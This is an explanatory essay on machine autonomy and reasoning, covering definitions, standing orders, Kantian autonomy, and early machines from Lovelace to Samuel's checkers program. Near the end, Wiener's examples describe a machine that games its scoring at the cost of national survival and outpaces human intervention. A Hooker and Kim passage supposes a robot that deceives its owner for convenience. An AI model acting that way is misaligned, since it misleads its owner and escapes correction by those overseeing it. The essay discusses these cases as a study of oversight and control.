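# Autonomy and reasoning in machines: what it means to act without external command

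## What it means to act without external command

Writers on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) call a machine's independence from instructions *autonomy*, and they usually count its ability to reason as part of *intelligence*. A machine can have a lot of one and very little of the other, although the two often increase together in the same product and people often use one word when they mean the other.

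A household thermostat acts unprompted but barely reasons. It turns the heating on and off all winter by comparing the room's temperature with a set number. A chess engine, the program that calculates moves inside chess software, reasons much more but acts only on command. The best engines play far better than any human. Yet *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), which sets out the protocol that connects many engines to the board on the screen, says that an engine must never start calculating until it receives the command "go". This rule applies even during the opponent's turn.

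### The basic terms

An external command is an instruction from outside the machine that starts, steers or stops what the machine does. Examples include pressing a button, typing a request and setting a dial. A drop in temperature that turns on the heating is not a command, because nobody issues it.

Used without qualification, "autonomy" means independence from external command. Current definitions differ more in wording than in substance. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, defines it as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They add that the user may be another AI agent, so an external command need not come from a person. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent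 Systems* (2026), an agent with high autonomy makes and carries out decisions on its own, while one with low autonomy repeatedly pauses for approval.

Agent researchers came to treat autonomy as a relation because independence is always from someone and in some respect. Philosophers also use the word in an older sense, to mean self-government by one's own reason. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) lists Kant's version of this sense alongside the engineer's definition, "absence of direct, real-time human intervention".

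Reasoning means drawing conclusions or forming plans from information, whether or not anyone then acts on them. A chess engine that analyses a finished game reasons just as much as one that is playing. Intelligence is broader: the general ability to solve problems and reach given goals. Among the many versions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) is that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who take intelligence to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Whose goals they are, and who told the agent to pursue them, does not come into it. (Another entry in the same collection does bring autonomy in, by requiring a general AI to acquire knowledge autonomously and improve itself through self-directed learning. So the two ideas were already mixing at the level of definitions.)

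Agency, the capacity to act toward goals, is the hardest of these words to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view ties agency to intentional action, which it explains by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. Critics reply that this is too restrictive, because some simple organisms seem to act without mental representations. Feng and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "intention" to mean any impetus to act. They distinguish agency from autonomy by example. A program whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

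### Five questions behind one phrase

"It acts without command" sounds like a plain statement of fact, but it could answer any of these questions:

1. Who or what starts the action?
2. Who can step in while it runs?
3. Who chooses the means?
4. Where did the goal come from?
5. Who can withdraw the machine's authority to act?

Most present-day AI agents are less independent in how they start than their advertising suggests. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, Ferreira (2026) observes that something outside the system (typically a request, an event, a command or a schedule) starts most agents, however many steps they then take by themselves. Ferreira contrasts this with a personal assistant that monitors its user's work, messages and health all day. Within a few minutes it picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages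 about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Without being asked, it must decide whether to interrupt, about which of the three, and when. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. Ferreira also counts an event as outside activation, so by this definition a thermostat merely reacts. If only an instruction from someone counts, the thermostat starts itself. Both usages are common, and neither is wrong.

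Military writers usually judge autonomy by whether a human can step in. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for a person before it continues, "on the loop" if it carries on but a person can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. As Scharre points out, autonomy in this sense concerns the machine's relationship to a human controller, not its intelligence. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a statement to diplomats from the Washington think tank where Scharre then worked, gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles and torpedoes, which no human can control after launch. Militaries had been using such weapons for more than seventy years, and the early ones were simple machines. The ability to step in also varies by degree. Feng and colleagues imagine several versions of the same research assistant.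 In one, the user can take over the work at any moment; in another, the user can pause it and ask for changes but cannot take over.

A machine can choose how to pursue a goal without choosing the goal itself, so the two choices need to be considered separately. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself, and perhaps picks the route, but a person picks the destination. AI agents built on language models mostly follow the same pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often specify the goals in ordinary language, and the agents then plan and use tools with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed.

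People disagree about how much the origin of an agent's goal should matter to whether the agent is autonomous. For Ferreira, autonomy depends on whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, meaning an authorization to act on that person's behalf which the person can revoke, and not on where the goal came from. A program that learns a game by playing against itself counts as autonomous on this view, even though people chose the game for it. Someone who thinks autonomy requires goals of one's own would say the program is not autonomous, but could agree with Ferreira on every fact about it.

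The mandate is also why withdrawing authority differs from stepping in. Stepping in changes what the machine is doing now, while withdrawing authority ends its entitlement to do it at all. The machine may still be physically able to carry on, much as a dismissed police officer still knows how to handcuff people. Ferreira distinguishes both from the owner's ability to shut the machine down. If one company runs an agent on its computers while a customer holds the mandate, the customer can end the agent's right to act for the customer and the company can switch it off, but neither power includes the other.

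### Orders that stay in force

People may still be following a command long after it was given. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gives the example of a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school to see whether her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or she can put up a notice in the hall once, telling him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice when he brings them home. Turing used the notice to show how a computer can repeat an operation by obeying the same stored instruction. The notice also illustrates a standing order, a single instruction that someone obeys repeatedly until a set condition is met.

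Owners of robot vacuum cleaners often give them standing commands. In iRobot's app, an owner can schedule a weekly job by choosing the days and start time, or select "Start when I leave home" to have the robot start when the house empties. If the owner set a weekly schedule a year ago, the robot that leaves its dock this morning is still following that command, though a visitor might think nobody had told it to do anything. The owner can suspend the command with a toggle or delete it.

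The robot is acting without external command only in the sense that nobody is giving it a command at the time. A stricter reading would also rule out standing orders, but a computer program is itself a set of instructions that somebody left behind. CNAS told the diplomats that even an autonomous weapon would operate "under programming instructions and rules of engagement written by humans". No computer has ever been autonomous on the stricter reading if programs count as commands. Counting only orders given at the time is too loose, because it makes a toaster autonomous once its lever is pushed down. A useful definition of autonomy therefore has to specify which commands count.

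Standing orders differ in how much they leave open. Tommy's notice fixes the occasion, the act and the goal. A cleaning schedule fixes the occasion and the job but leaves the path across the carpet to the robot. The mandate given to Ferreira's all-day assistant is also a standing order, but it specifies what the user cares about and leaves the assistant to judge when the occasion has come. All three act under orders, but the assistant has far more left to work out. Reasoning begins to matter to autonomy in the gaps that an order leaves.

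### Four examples compared

The table answers the five questions for three machines and one person, and adds a column for reasoning. The person is the human computer Turing described, a clerk who did calculations for a living. The clerk follows fixed rules from a book, which is altered for each new job, and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". For the comparison, we assume the clerk is also very good at mathematics.

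| | Who or what starts it? | Who can step in? | Who chooses the means? | Where did the goal come from? | Who can withdraw authority? | How much reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The device, when the room cools, under a standing order | The occupant, if at home | The manufacturer; the device has one switch | The occupant, who set the temperature | The occupant | Almost none |
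| Chess computer that replies to its opponent | The opponent's move, which triggers a "go" | The user, even in mid-calculation | The program | The programmers, who built it to win | The user | A great deal, about chess only |
| Robot vacuum cleaner on a timer | The clock, under a standing order | The owner | The robot, which finds its own path | The owner, who wants a clean floor | The owner | Little |
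| Skilled clerk under detailed orders | The employer, job by job | The employer | The employer, through the book of rules | The employer | The employer | A great deal, most of it unused |

Reasoning well, starting without a command and choosing one's own actions are separate abilities. The chess computer and the clerk can both reason well, and both wait for someone else to start them, but only the computer chooses its own moves. The thermostat and the vacuum cleaner both run on standing orders and do very little reasoning, yet the vacuum cleaner finds its own way around the furniture. Even that freedom need not involve much reasoning. The *iRobot Roomba 694 Robot Vacuum Review* describes a basic model that keeps no map of the room and moves by random pathing, so it has no reason for turning one way rather than another, even though nobody tells it where to turn.

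The table covers only the job, and within the job it is accurate to call the clerk less autonomous than a vacuum cleaner, though people tend to resist describing an accomplished adult this way. AI developers can put a machine in the same position. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent with high capability, meaning that it performs well on tests, still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Scharre similarly notes that military robots do not take over more tasks from humans just because they reason better about a task; someone has to hand those tasks over. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists an agent's reasoning powers separately from its authority over other agents in its inventory of what an agent needs for its work.

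Two of the table's columns vary less than real cases do. In all four rows, someone can step in and someone can withdraw authority. But nobody can do anything about a fire-and-forget torpedo after launch, and Ferreira's self-taught game player answers to nobody who holds a mandate.

Four examples are enough to show that autonomy and reasoning can occur separately, but not that they are unrelated, and there are signs that they are related. Feng and colleagues say that a not-so-capable agent can work autonomously when its tasks are simple and well defined, which suggests that it would do badly alone on harder ones. People leave a thermostat unsupervised because it can get so little wrong. The table therefore cannot settle whether autonomy and reasoning are independent or, if they are not, where one depends on the other.

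People often treat autonomy and reasoning as the same thing, though a thermostat is enough to show that they differ. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for the Berlin research institute HIIG, Thomas Christian Bächle finds that popular discussion and much academic work use "autonomous" for anything related to AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) openly uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, since autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs rather than how much it does without its user. By that method, Turing's clerk would score as highly autonomous despite not being allowed to change any step of the calculation.

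## Autonomy as rule by one's own reason: Kant and after

In the 1780s, Immanuel Kant began a philosophical tradition that ties autonomy to reasoning. In this tradition, a person is autonomous only if her own reason governs what she does; it is not enough that nobody gives her orders. A thermostat could never be autonomous in this sense, however long it runs unattended. Some of the current confusion about machines comes from using Kant's word for the ability to run unattended.

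### From cities to persons

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". The Greeks used it mainly of city-states that governed themselves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. But *Antigone's Autonomy* (McNeill, 2011) traces the earliest recorded use to Sophocles' *Antigone*, where the word describes a woman who buries her dead brother against the king's orders. The chorus meant it as a reproach, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Autonomy*, because Antigone had put her own judgment above the laws of the city.

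Plato and Aristotle had a similar idea, though they did not call people autonomous. According to another article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the rational part of the soul is the most essentially human part. If that part is most truly you, you rule yourself when it is in control. Someone ruled by appetite does not rule herself, even if she has no master.

From the Renaissance on, writers again applied the word "autonomy" to states, and also to reformed churches that had thrown off the pope's authority (*Stoic Autonomy*, 2003). Jean-Jacques Rousseau later described a moral freedom that consists in "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself", but did not call it "autonomy". Kant did use the word, and *How Can Freedom Be a Law to Itself?* traces his first securely dated use to the transcript of his 1784 lectures on natural law.

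Kant was writing his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* during the same months, and Kleingeld (2018), in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, argues that the lectures explain his meaning better than Rousseau does. Kant told his students that a law is just if the whole people could have agreed to it, even if they never vote on it. The lawmaker only has to treat the law as if it came from everyone's consent. Similarly, Kant asked a person deciding how to act to treat the principle behind her action as if she were making it law for every rational being, and to see whether it could be such a law.

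The usual English gloss, "self-legislation", is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests that a person could make a moral law and later repeal it. Kleingeld stresses that Kant thought neither the validity nor the content of the highest moral principle was up to the individual. She and Marcus Willaschek go further and argue that, for Kant, people do not legislate that principle at all, only more specific moral laws, such as the one that requires promoting other people's happiness. *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law* defends this reading.

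### Why freedom needed a law

Kant's argument from freedom to reason starts with the will, which he describes as a kind of cause that belongs to living beings that can reason. The will has negative freedom if nothing outside it makes it act. Outside causes include other people's orders, but also the person's own appetites and her wish to be happy. Negative freedom is only the absence of such causes, so a purely random movement would have it too. Kant also held that every cause works according to some law. A free will must therefore follow a law, and if that law came from elsewhere, the will would not be free. So the will must be a law to itself, and this is positive freedom, or autonomy.

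Such a law cannot depend on what a particular person wants, because Kant counts wants as outside influences. Without them, all that remains is the form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone. Kant therefore arrives at the categorical imperative: act only on a principle that you could at the same time will as a universal law. He concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

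Kant contrasts autonomy with heteronomy, or rule by something else. A car dealer might tell a customer about a fault in the gearbox even though nobody has asked and no law obliges him to mention it. He wants to keep his reputation for honesty, and he correctly judges that it is worth more than this one sale. He acts without external command and he reasons well. But his principle amounts to "be honest if you want a good name", so his desire for a good name rules him, and he would have no reason to be honest if he lost that desire. Kant would call the principle heteronomous because the dealer's reason has found the means to something he wants but has not supplied the law that governs him.

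The two senses also come apart in the other direction. Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, contrasts a person who pays taxes to avoid a penalty with one who pays because it is right. The state commands both of them to pay, and on her account the conscientious taxpayer acts autonomously anyway. (Richard McCarty, who discusses her example in About the Groundwork's *Autonomy and Heteronomy*, objects that Kant applied these words to wills and principles and never to single acts. The objection is probably right about Kant, which is why it is safer to call the dealer's principle heteronomous than his act.)

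Kantians disagree about who the lawgiver is. Thorpe and Demirli (2024), in *Three aspects of Kantian Autonomy*, report Onora O'Neill's view that the law is reason's own and not any individual's. They themselves think that particular people do the legislating, but that the laws bind others as well, as laws made by fellow citizens do. On the more common reading, which takes autonomy as self-governance, a will could apparently be autonomous if it were alone in the universe. Thorpe and Demirli deny this, because for them autonomy essentially concerns how one deals with other agents. (A robot alone in the universe would be perfectly independent, for want of anyone to command it.)

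The more obvious worry is that no creature may be as free of its appetites as Kant requires. He answered that people can regard themselves from two standpoints: as part of nature, where causes determine everything they do, and as beings who act under laws of reason. Critics find this extravagant if it means that a second, timeless self moves the body. Thomas Hill suggests a more modest reading, that Kant is only describing how we have to think of ourselves when we think of ourselves as free.

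### How much reasoning does self-government take?

Most philosophers who write about autonomy today mean something less exalted than Kant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes Kant's moral autonomy from *personal autonomy*, which a person can have in any part of her life, whether or not morality is involved. On most accounts, a villain can be autonomous. The puzzle now is what makes a motive a person's own. Nobody commands an addict to take the drug, yet many addicts do not seem to be governing themselves when they take it.

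Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin answered that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. She is autonomous with respect to smoking if she is content to be a smoker or manages to stop, but not if she cannot bring the craving into line with what she wants to want. This takes rather little reasoning, since she only has to be able to step back and take a view of her own desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that this view need not be especially rational or well informed. On a strict version of the account, an addict who does not object to her addiction governs herself.

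This account also requires rather little independence. Turing's rule-bound clerk could be personally autonomous if he had thought about his job and wanted to work that way. Some philosophers find this hard to accept and add that other people must not constrain the person in forming her desires and plans. Even someone who freely chose a life under another's command would then not count as autonomous. But these philosophers seem to be judging ways of life, and rating those of nuns and soldiers poorly.

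The main problem with the Frankfurt and Dworkin account is that a person's attitudes toward her desires can themselves come from outside her. If the smoker disapproves of her craving only because her parents drummed the disapproval into her, it is unclear why the disapproval should count as more truly hers than the craving. If she has to endorse the disapproval as well, the same question arises about that endorsement, and so on without end.

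One response is to require more of the person's reasoning. John Christman and Alfred Mele hold, roughly, that a self-governing person can assess her motives against everything else she believes and wants, and adjust them accordingly. She may have many false beliefs, as long as she can work out what follows from them. Someone whose schooling destroyed her ability to question her own attitudes would not be self-governing, because she would in effect be governed by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her "programmers". Accounts of this kind often add that the person must be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to. This condition also matters in the dispute over whether a machine could revise its final goal.

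Others think that good inference is not enough if it has lost touch with the facts. On reasons-responsive accounts, which Susan Wolf among others defends, a person's motives have to respond to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons there actually are. Imagine a man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning his water, and who plans his life around this with great care and consistency. He may well satisfy Christman and Mele. If no evidence could ever move him, a reasons-responsive theorist would deny that he governs himself, since he cannot tell what he has reason to do. (There is also a stricter school, the incompatibilists, for whom nobody governs herself if causes beyond her control fully determine her motives. No amount of reasoning would help.)

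The opposite objection is that these accounts make the autonomous person sound like a cold calculator. Frankfurt himself came to give more weight to what people care about. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* goes furthest, arguing that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy and that autonomous acts flow from a person's substantive commitments. A father who walks out of a meeting because his daughter's school has called may not deliberate at all. On the care-based view, he is governing himself as fully as anyone can, because caring about her connects what he wants at that moment to what he values. The argument for this view is that a minimal standard of rational self-appraisal faces fatal counterexamples, while under a demanding one too many ordinary people fail to count as autonomous.

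Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy requires rational capacities, meaning an ability to recognise and act on good reasons. Views that leave this ability out are called "formal" views. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* argues that their defenders struggle to explain how autonomous agents could be robustly responsible for their choices, or why autonomy is worth promoting. They also have to explain why autonomy should depend so much on whether a person has her facts right and so little on whether she can see what is worth doing. The worry about requiring rational capacities is political. Autonomy is supposed to protect people from others who would control them for their own good, so it is risky to make that protection depend on reasoning well. This seems a good reason to require only as much reasoning ability as most adults have, but not much of a reason to require none, and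 few people in this debate want to go that far. Even Frankfurt's contented addict has to be able to reflect on what she wants, an ability that a robot vacuum cleaner lacks.

### Hooker and Kim's ethical machine

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who teach business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the Kantian idea to machines. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, complain that AI researchers define autonomy as independence and then worry, understandably, about machines that set their own agenda. They compare this to a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and insists that it is his autonomous choice. The child has confused being autonomous with saying whatever he likes. Their own argument goes like this:

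1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first step relies on an idea derived from Kant's two standpoints. Hooker and Kim define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both, because you may be doing it after hearing that it works. The reasons need not be good, and behaviour can be an action even though physical causes determine the whole process. Being made of circuits therefore does not by itself rule out a machine.

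Hooker and Kim ground ethics in what they call the universality of reason. If my reasons justify an act for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose I lie because it is convenient. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe the lies and there would be no point in telling them, so I cannot coherently adopt that policy. Some lies pass this test, such as that of the office workers who told the Nazi police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They wanted only to avoid giving the family away, and they would still achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them. Hooker and Kim use a similar argument to derive a duty not to interfere with other agents' plans, and conclude that truly autonomous machines would not take over or oppress us.

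The weak point in Hooker and Kim's argument is the claim that unethical reasons are incoherent. Someone who pleads a headache to get out of a dinner party wants to stay at home and expects her hosts to believe her, because people are mostly truthful about headaches. That reason completely explains her lie, even though the excuse would stop working if everyone used it. Hooker and Kim need the further claim that acting for a reason means adopting a policy for everybody, which is a contested part of Kantian ethics and does not follow from the idea of explanation. Specialists also dispute the argument's foundations. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that Korsgaard, on whom Hooker and Kim draw, cannot make self-legislation the basic source of norms without making those norms arbitrary.

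Hooker and Kim also face a version of an old objection to Kant. Henry Sidgwick argued in 1888 that if acting autonomously is acting freely, then wrongdoers do not act freely and nobody can hold them responsible. Kant's defenders usually reply that autonomy is a capacity, which people keep even when they behave badly, though McCarty thinks this reply fails. Hooker and Kim can hardly use it, because a truly autonomous machine could then have the capacity and still do something dreadful. Their conclusion needs the machine's every action to come from reasons that pass the tests, which is a much stronger condition than being able to reason.

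Even if all of that can be repaired, the argument does not establish how a merely independent machine will behave. A robot that deceives its owner because deception is convenient is not a counterexample, since on Hooker and Kim's definitions it has not acted autonomously, but it has still deceived its owner.

Hooker and Kim acknowledge that an independent machine can ignore whatever code of ethics its makers put into it, and they want policymakers to insist on true autonomy alongside independence. Their paper can be read as a specification for a truly autonomous machine, which would form its own plans of action, give the real reason for each one, and test those reasons against the ethical principles. The real reason has to be stated in full generality. Otherwise a designer could let a self-driving ambulance use its siren on non-emergency trips by writing a separate rule for every route and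 hour, each too narrow to do any harm if everyone followed it. A neural network's output is by itself only a cause, not a reason. Hooker and Kim call building such a machine "an extremely daunting challenge" and suspect that it may be possible only in limited domains, such as driving or household chores. This seems to be the best case for the paper, but it makes the title less reassuring, because removing the human operator does nothing to make a machine truly autonomous.

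Others would rather stop calling machines autonomous. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will. It says we should call robots independent instead, because programming and outside inputs determine what they do. Hooker and Kim would accept the distinction between autonomy and independence but reject this argument for it, since they think physical causes determine human reasoning just as thoroughly.

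The Cape Town article also observes that when people call something autonomous, they tend to believe it should be able to act morally and answer for what it does. They are right in Kant's sense of the word, which includes reasoning, and on nearly all later accounts an autonomous agent that cannot reason at all is close to a contradiction. Engineers adopted the word without requiring reasoning, so in their sense a thermostat is autonomous. Since Kantian language still appears even in military writing about weapons, a reader can easily take "fully autonomous" to mean that a machine has a mind when it does not.

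## Machines under orders, 1843 to 1960

A century before the first electronic computers, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace argued that a computing machine could only do what people ordered it to do. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator designed by Charles Babbage. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, described it in French in 1842. Lovelace translated his article the next year and added long notes. Nobody built a full-scale Engine, so her notes are the main way Babbage's most advanced ideas reached later readers, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

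Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine* divides mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws that a device can carry out, and a part "demanding the intervention of reasoning", which belongs to the understanding. It assigns the Engine only the mechanical part. Lovelace went further in the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, writing that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Ada Lovelace* (2012) explains that people were still unsure what Babbage's invention amounted to, and that Lovelace wanted to warn against exaggerated ideas about it.

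Her remark makes two claims, that nothing new comes from the machine and that the machine does what people know how to tell it to do. Either could be true without the other. A scout ordered to find a way across a river is still following orders if she finds a crossing that nobody had thought of. A doorbell with a short circuit rings without anyone's order but produces nothing new.

### Turing's replies

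In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing addressed Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. He first asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He then considered a version of the objection that he thought was better, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

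Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that finding anything surprising takes the same creative act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. This is fair, but surprise is a low standard, since dice can surprise people too. Turing did show that a programmer can write every instruction and still not know the result, but not that the machine acted without orders, because he had presumably told each machine that surprised him to run.

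Turing suggested that people build a simple "child machine" and teach it instead of programming an adult mind. Because the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil, Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes him calling it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange the machine's experiences so that they build it into a form the teacher had planned in advance.

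This reply mainly addresses the words "know how to". A taught machine may do things that nobody could have spelled out in advance, yet still do them only when told. In one of Turing's examples, a machine is built to carry out any instruction it classes as well established. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records that the teacher said so. It combines this with a stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, derives the instruction to do its homework, and starts the work. The machine obeys by reasoning, and one that reasoned better would presumably obey more reliably.

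### The tortoise and the theorem prover

Ordinary English made it hard to separate obedience from stupidity. *Can Machines Think?* quotes a dictionary definition that extends the word "machine" to a person who acts "merely from habit or obedience to a rule, without intelligence". Within a few years of Turing's paper, however, there were machines that were obedient but not stupid.

William Grey Walter, a neurologist in Bristol, built a pair of small three-wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie around 1948. He called them tortoises because each had a shell. Six more followed for the Festival of Britain in 1951. *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* counts them among the first autonomous robots, though they had few parts. Walter (1953) describes the circuit in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it. A photocell, which senses light, turned with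 the steering so that it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. A switch closed when the shell hit something. Both sensors fed a pair of valve amplifiers, which worked relays (electrical switches) that set the two motors running fast, slowly or not at all.

In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the driving motor at half speed, so the tortoise moved slowly in loops while its photocell swept the room. When the photocell detected a moderate light, the steering motor stopped, the driving motor went to full speed and the tortoise headed for the light. A very bright light restarted the steering motor at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. If the shell touched an obstacle, the switch fed the amplifiers' output back to their input. The circuit then switched back and forth between two states, so the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it came free.

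The tortoises needed no extra decision-making parts to recharge. Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch that also contained a charger. With a full battery, a tortoise approached the lamp until the light became too bright, then turned away. *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes the result as a dance in front of the hutch. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers became less sensitive, so the tortoise responded to the lamp as it would to a moderate light and drove in. Once it had charged, the lamp was too bright again and the tortoise left.

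Elsie recharged without a command, timer or schedule, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner set to leave its dock every Monday. Its wiring was the nearest thing it had to a standing order. An onlooker with a torch could have led it about, but only by changing what it sensed. Elsie also did no reasoning, and would have driven just as readily to a suitable lamp with no charger behind it and run flat there. Its independence therefore depended a good deal on how Walter had arranged the room.

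According to Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, Walter suggested that the tortoises had free will and reported that one of them flickered and jigged in front of a mirror. In an animal, he wrote, such behaviour "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". TIME's *Science* credited the pair with enough intelligence for a simple, happy life. The mirror behaviour may have a simpler explanation in the circuit. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that was on only while the steering motor ran. When the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. Without the reflection, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. Later roboticists deliberately left out planning and built much more capable machines than Elsie.

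The Logic Theorist of 1956 was nearly her opposite. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program held the book's axioms and any theorems already available to it, and worked backwards from the statement it had to prove.

It first looked for an axiom or known theorem that would turn into the target if it replaced some of the symbols. One early theorem, for instance, is that a statement which implies its own falsehood is false:

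1. Start from the axiom "if A or A, then A".
2. Put "not-p" in place of A, which gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p".
3. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p".
4. The result is "if p implies not-p, then not-p", which is the theorem.

When no substitution worked, the program switched to an easier problem. To prove B, it might look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it might find a known "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". These problems could produce others, so the program had a growing tree of possibilities to search. It used rules of thumb, such as comparing only formulas of roughly similar shape, to skip unpromising ones. Trying every possible proof in order would eventually have proved the easy theorems but hardly ever the harder ones.

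The Logic Theorist was given the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia* and proved 38 of them. Burck (1964), in a report for *Fortune* titled *Will the computer outwit man?*, adds that at least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine originates nothing, since the programmers had supplied the rules and the search method but not that proof, which was not in the book either.

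The Logic Theorist did not refute the claim about orders. It did nothing until somebody ran it, and then it worked on the theorem somebody had given it. It chose which subproblem to try next, but it had no way to pick out a theorem that would be interesting to prove. It stopped when it found a proof or ran out of time or memory. Language models that reason only when someone prompts them are in much the same position today.

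Independence and reasoning were separate in these two machines. Elsie could roam a room all day but could not derive one statement from another, while the Logic Theorist could prove theorems but could not start its next proof without help.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. Wiener saw danger in how people moved from this claim about originality to one about control, concluding that people can always intervene in a machine they made.

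Wiener's main argument is that people may realize too late that a machine needs correcting. Machines do many things faster than people can, so people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. A switch that stops the machine helps only if someone knows early enough that it needs stopping. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

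The bottle factory example does not require an intelligent machine, and Wiener says explicitly that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are. Learning makes the problem worse because it changes the machine's policy after the designer has finished building it. His example was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also uses past games to adjust the weights to match those that went with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, and so was no longer under that person's "completely effective control".

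Norbert Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch weapons. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

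Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer specified. He thought the same was true of learning. As Burck explains, the checkers program learned by using routines Samuel had given it, one for remembering past positions and how they turned out, and another for improving the way it judged positions.

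Samuel and Wiener were talking about different kinds of independence. Samuel asked where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener asked whether anyone can intervene in time. Both seem to have been right on their central points. The checkers program had only the goal that Samuel gave it, and a factory with no will can still bankrupt its owner. Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument, because an intention derived by rule from the programmer's may be one that the programmer never foresaw and would have hated.

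Samuel and Wiener disagreed about control. Burck reports Samuel's view that people will stay in charge because building better machines requires them to understand more, and the more they understand a machine, the better they can control it. Wiener argues that this understanding may come late. Samuel said his program beat him because it could carry out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This supports Wiener's point, since nobody could check that analysis before the next move.

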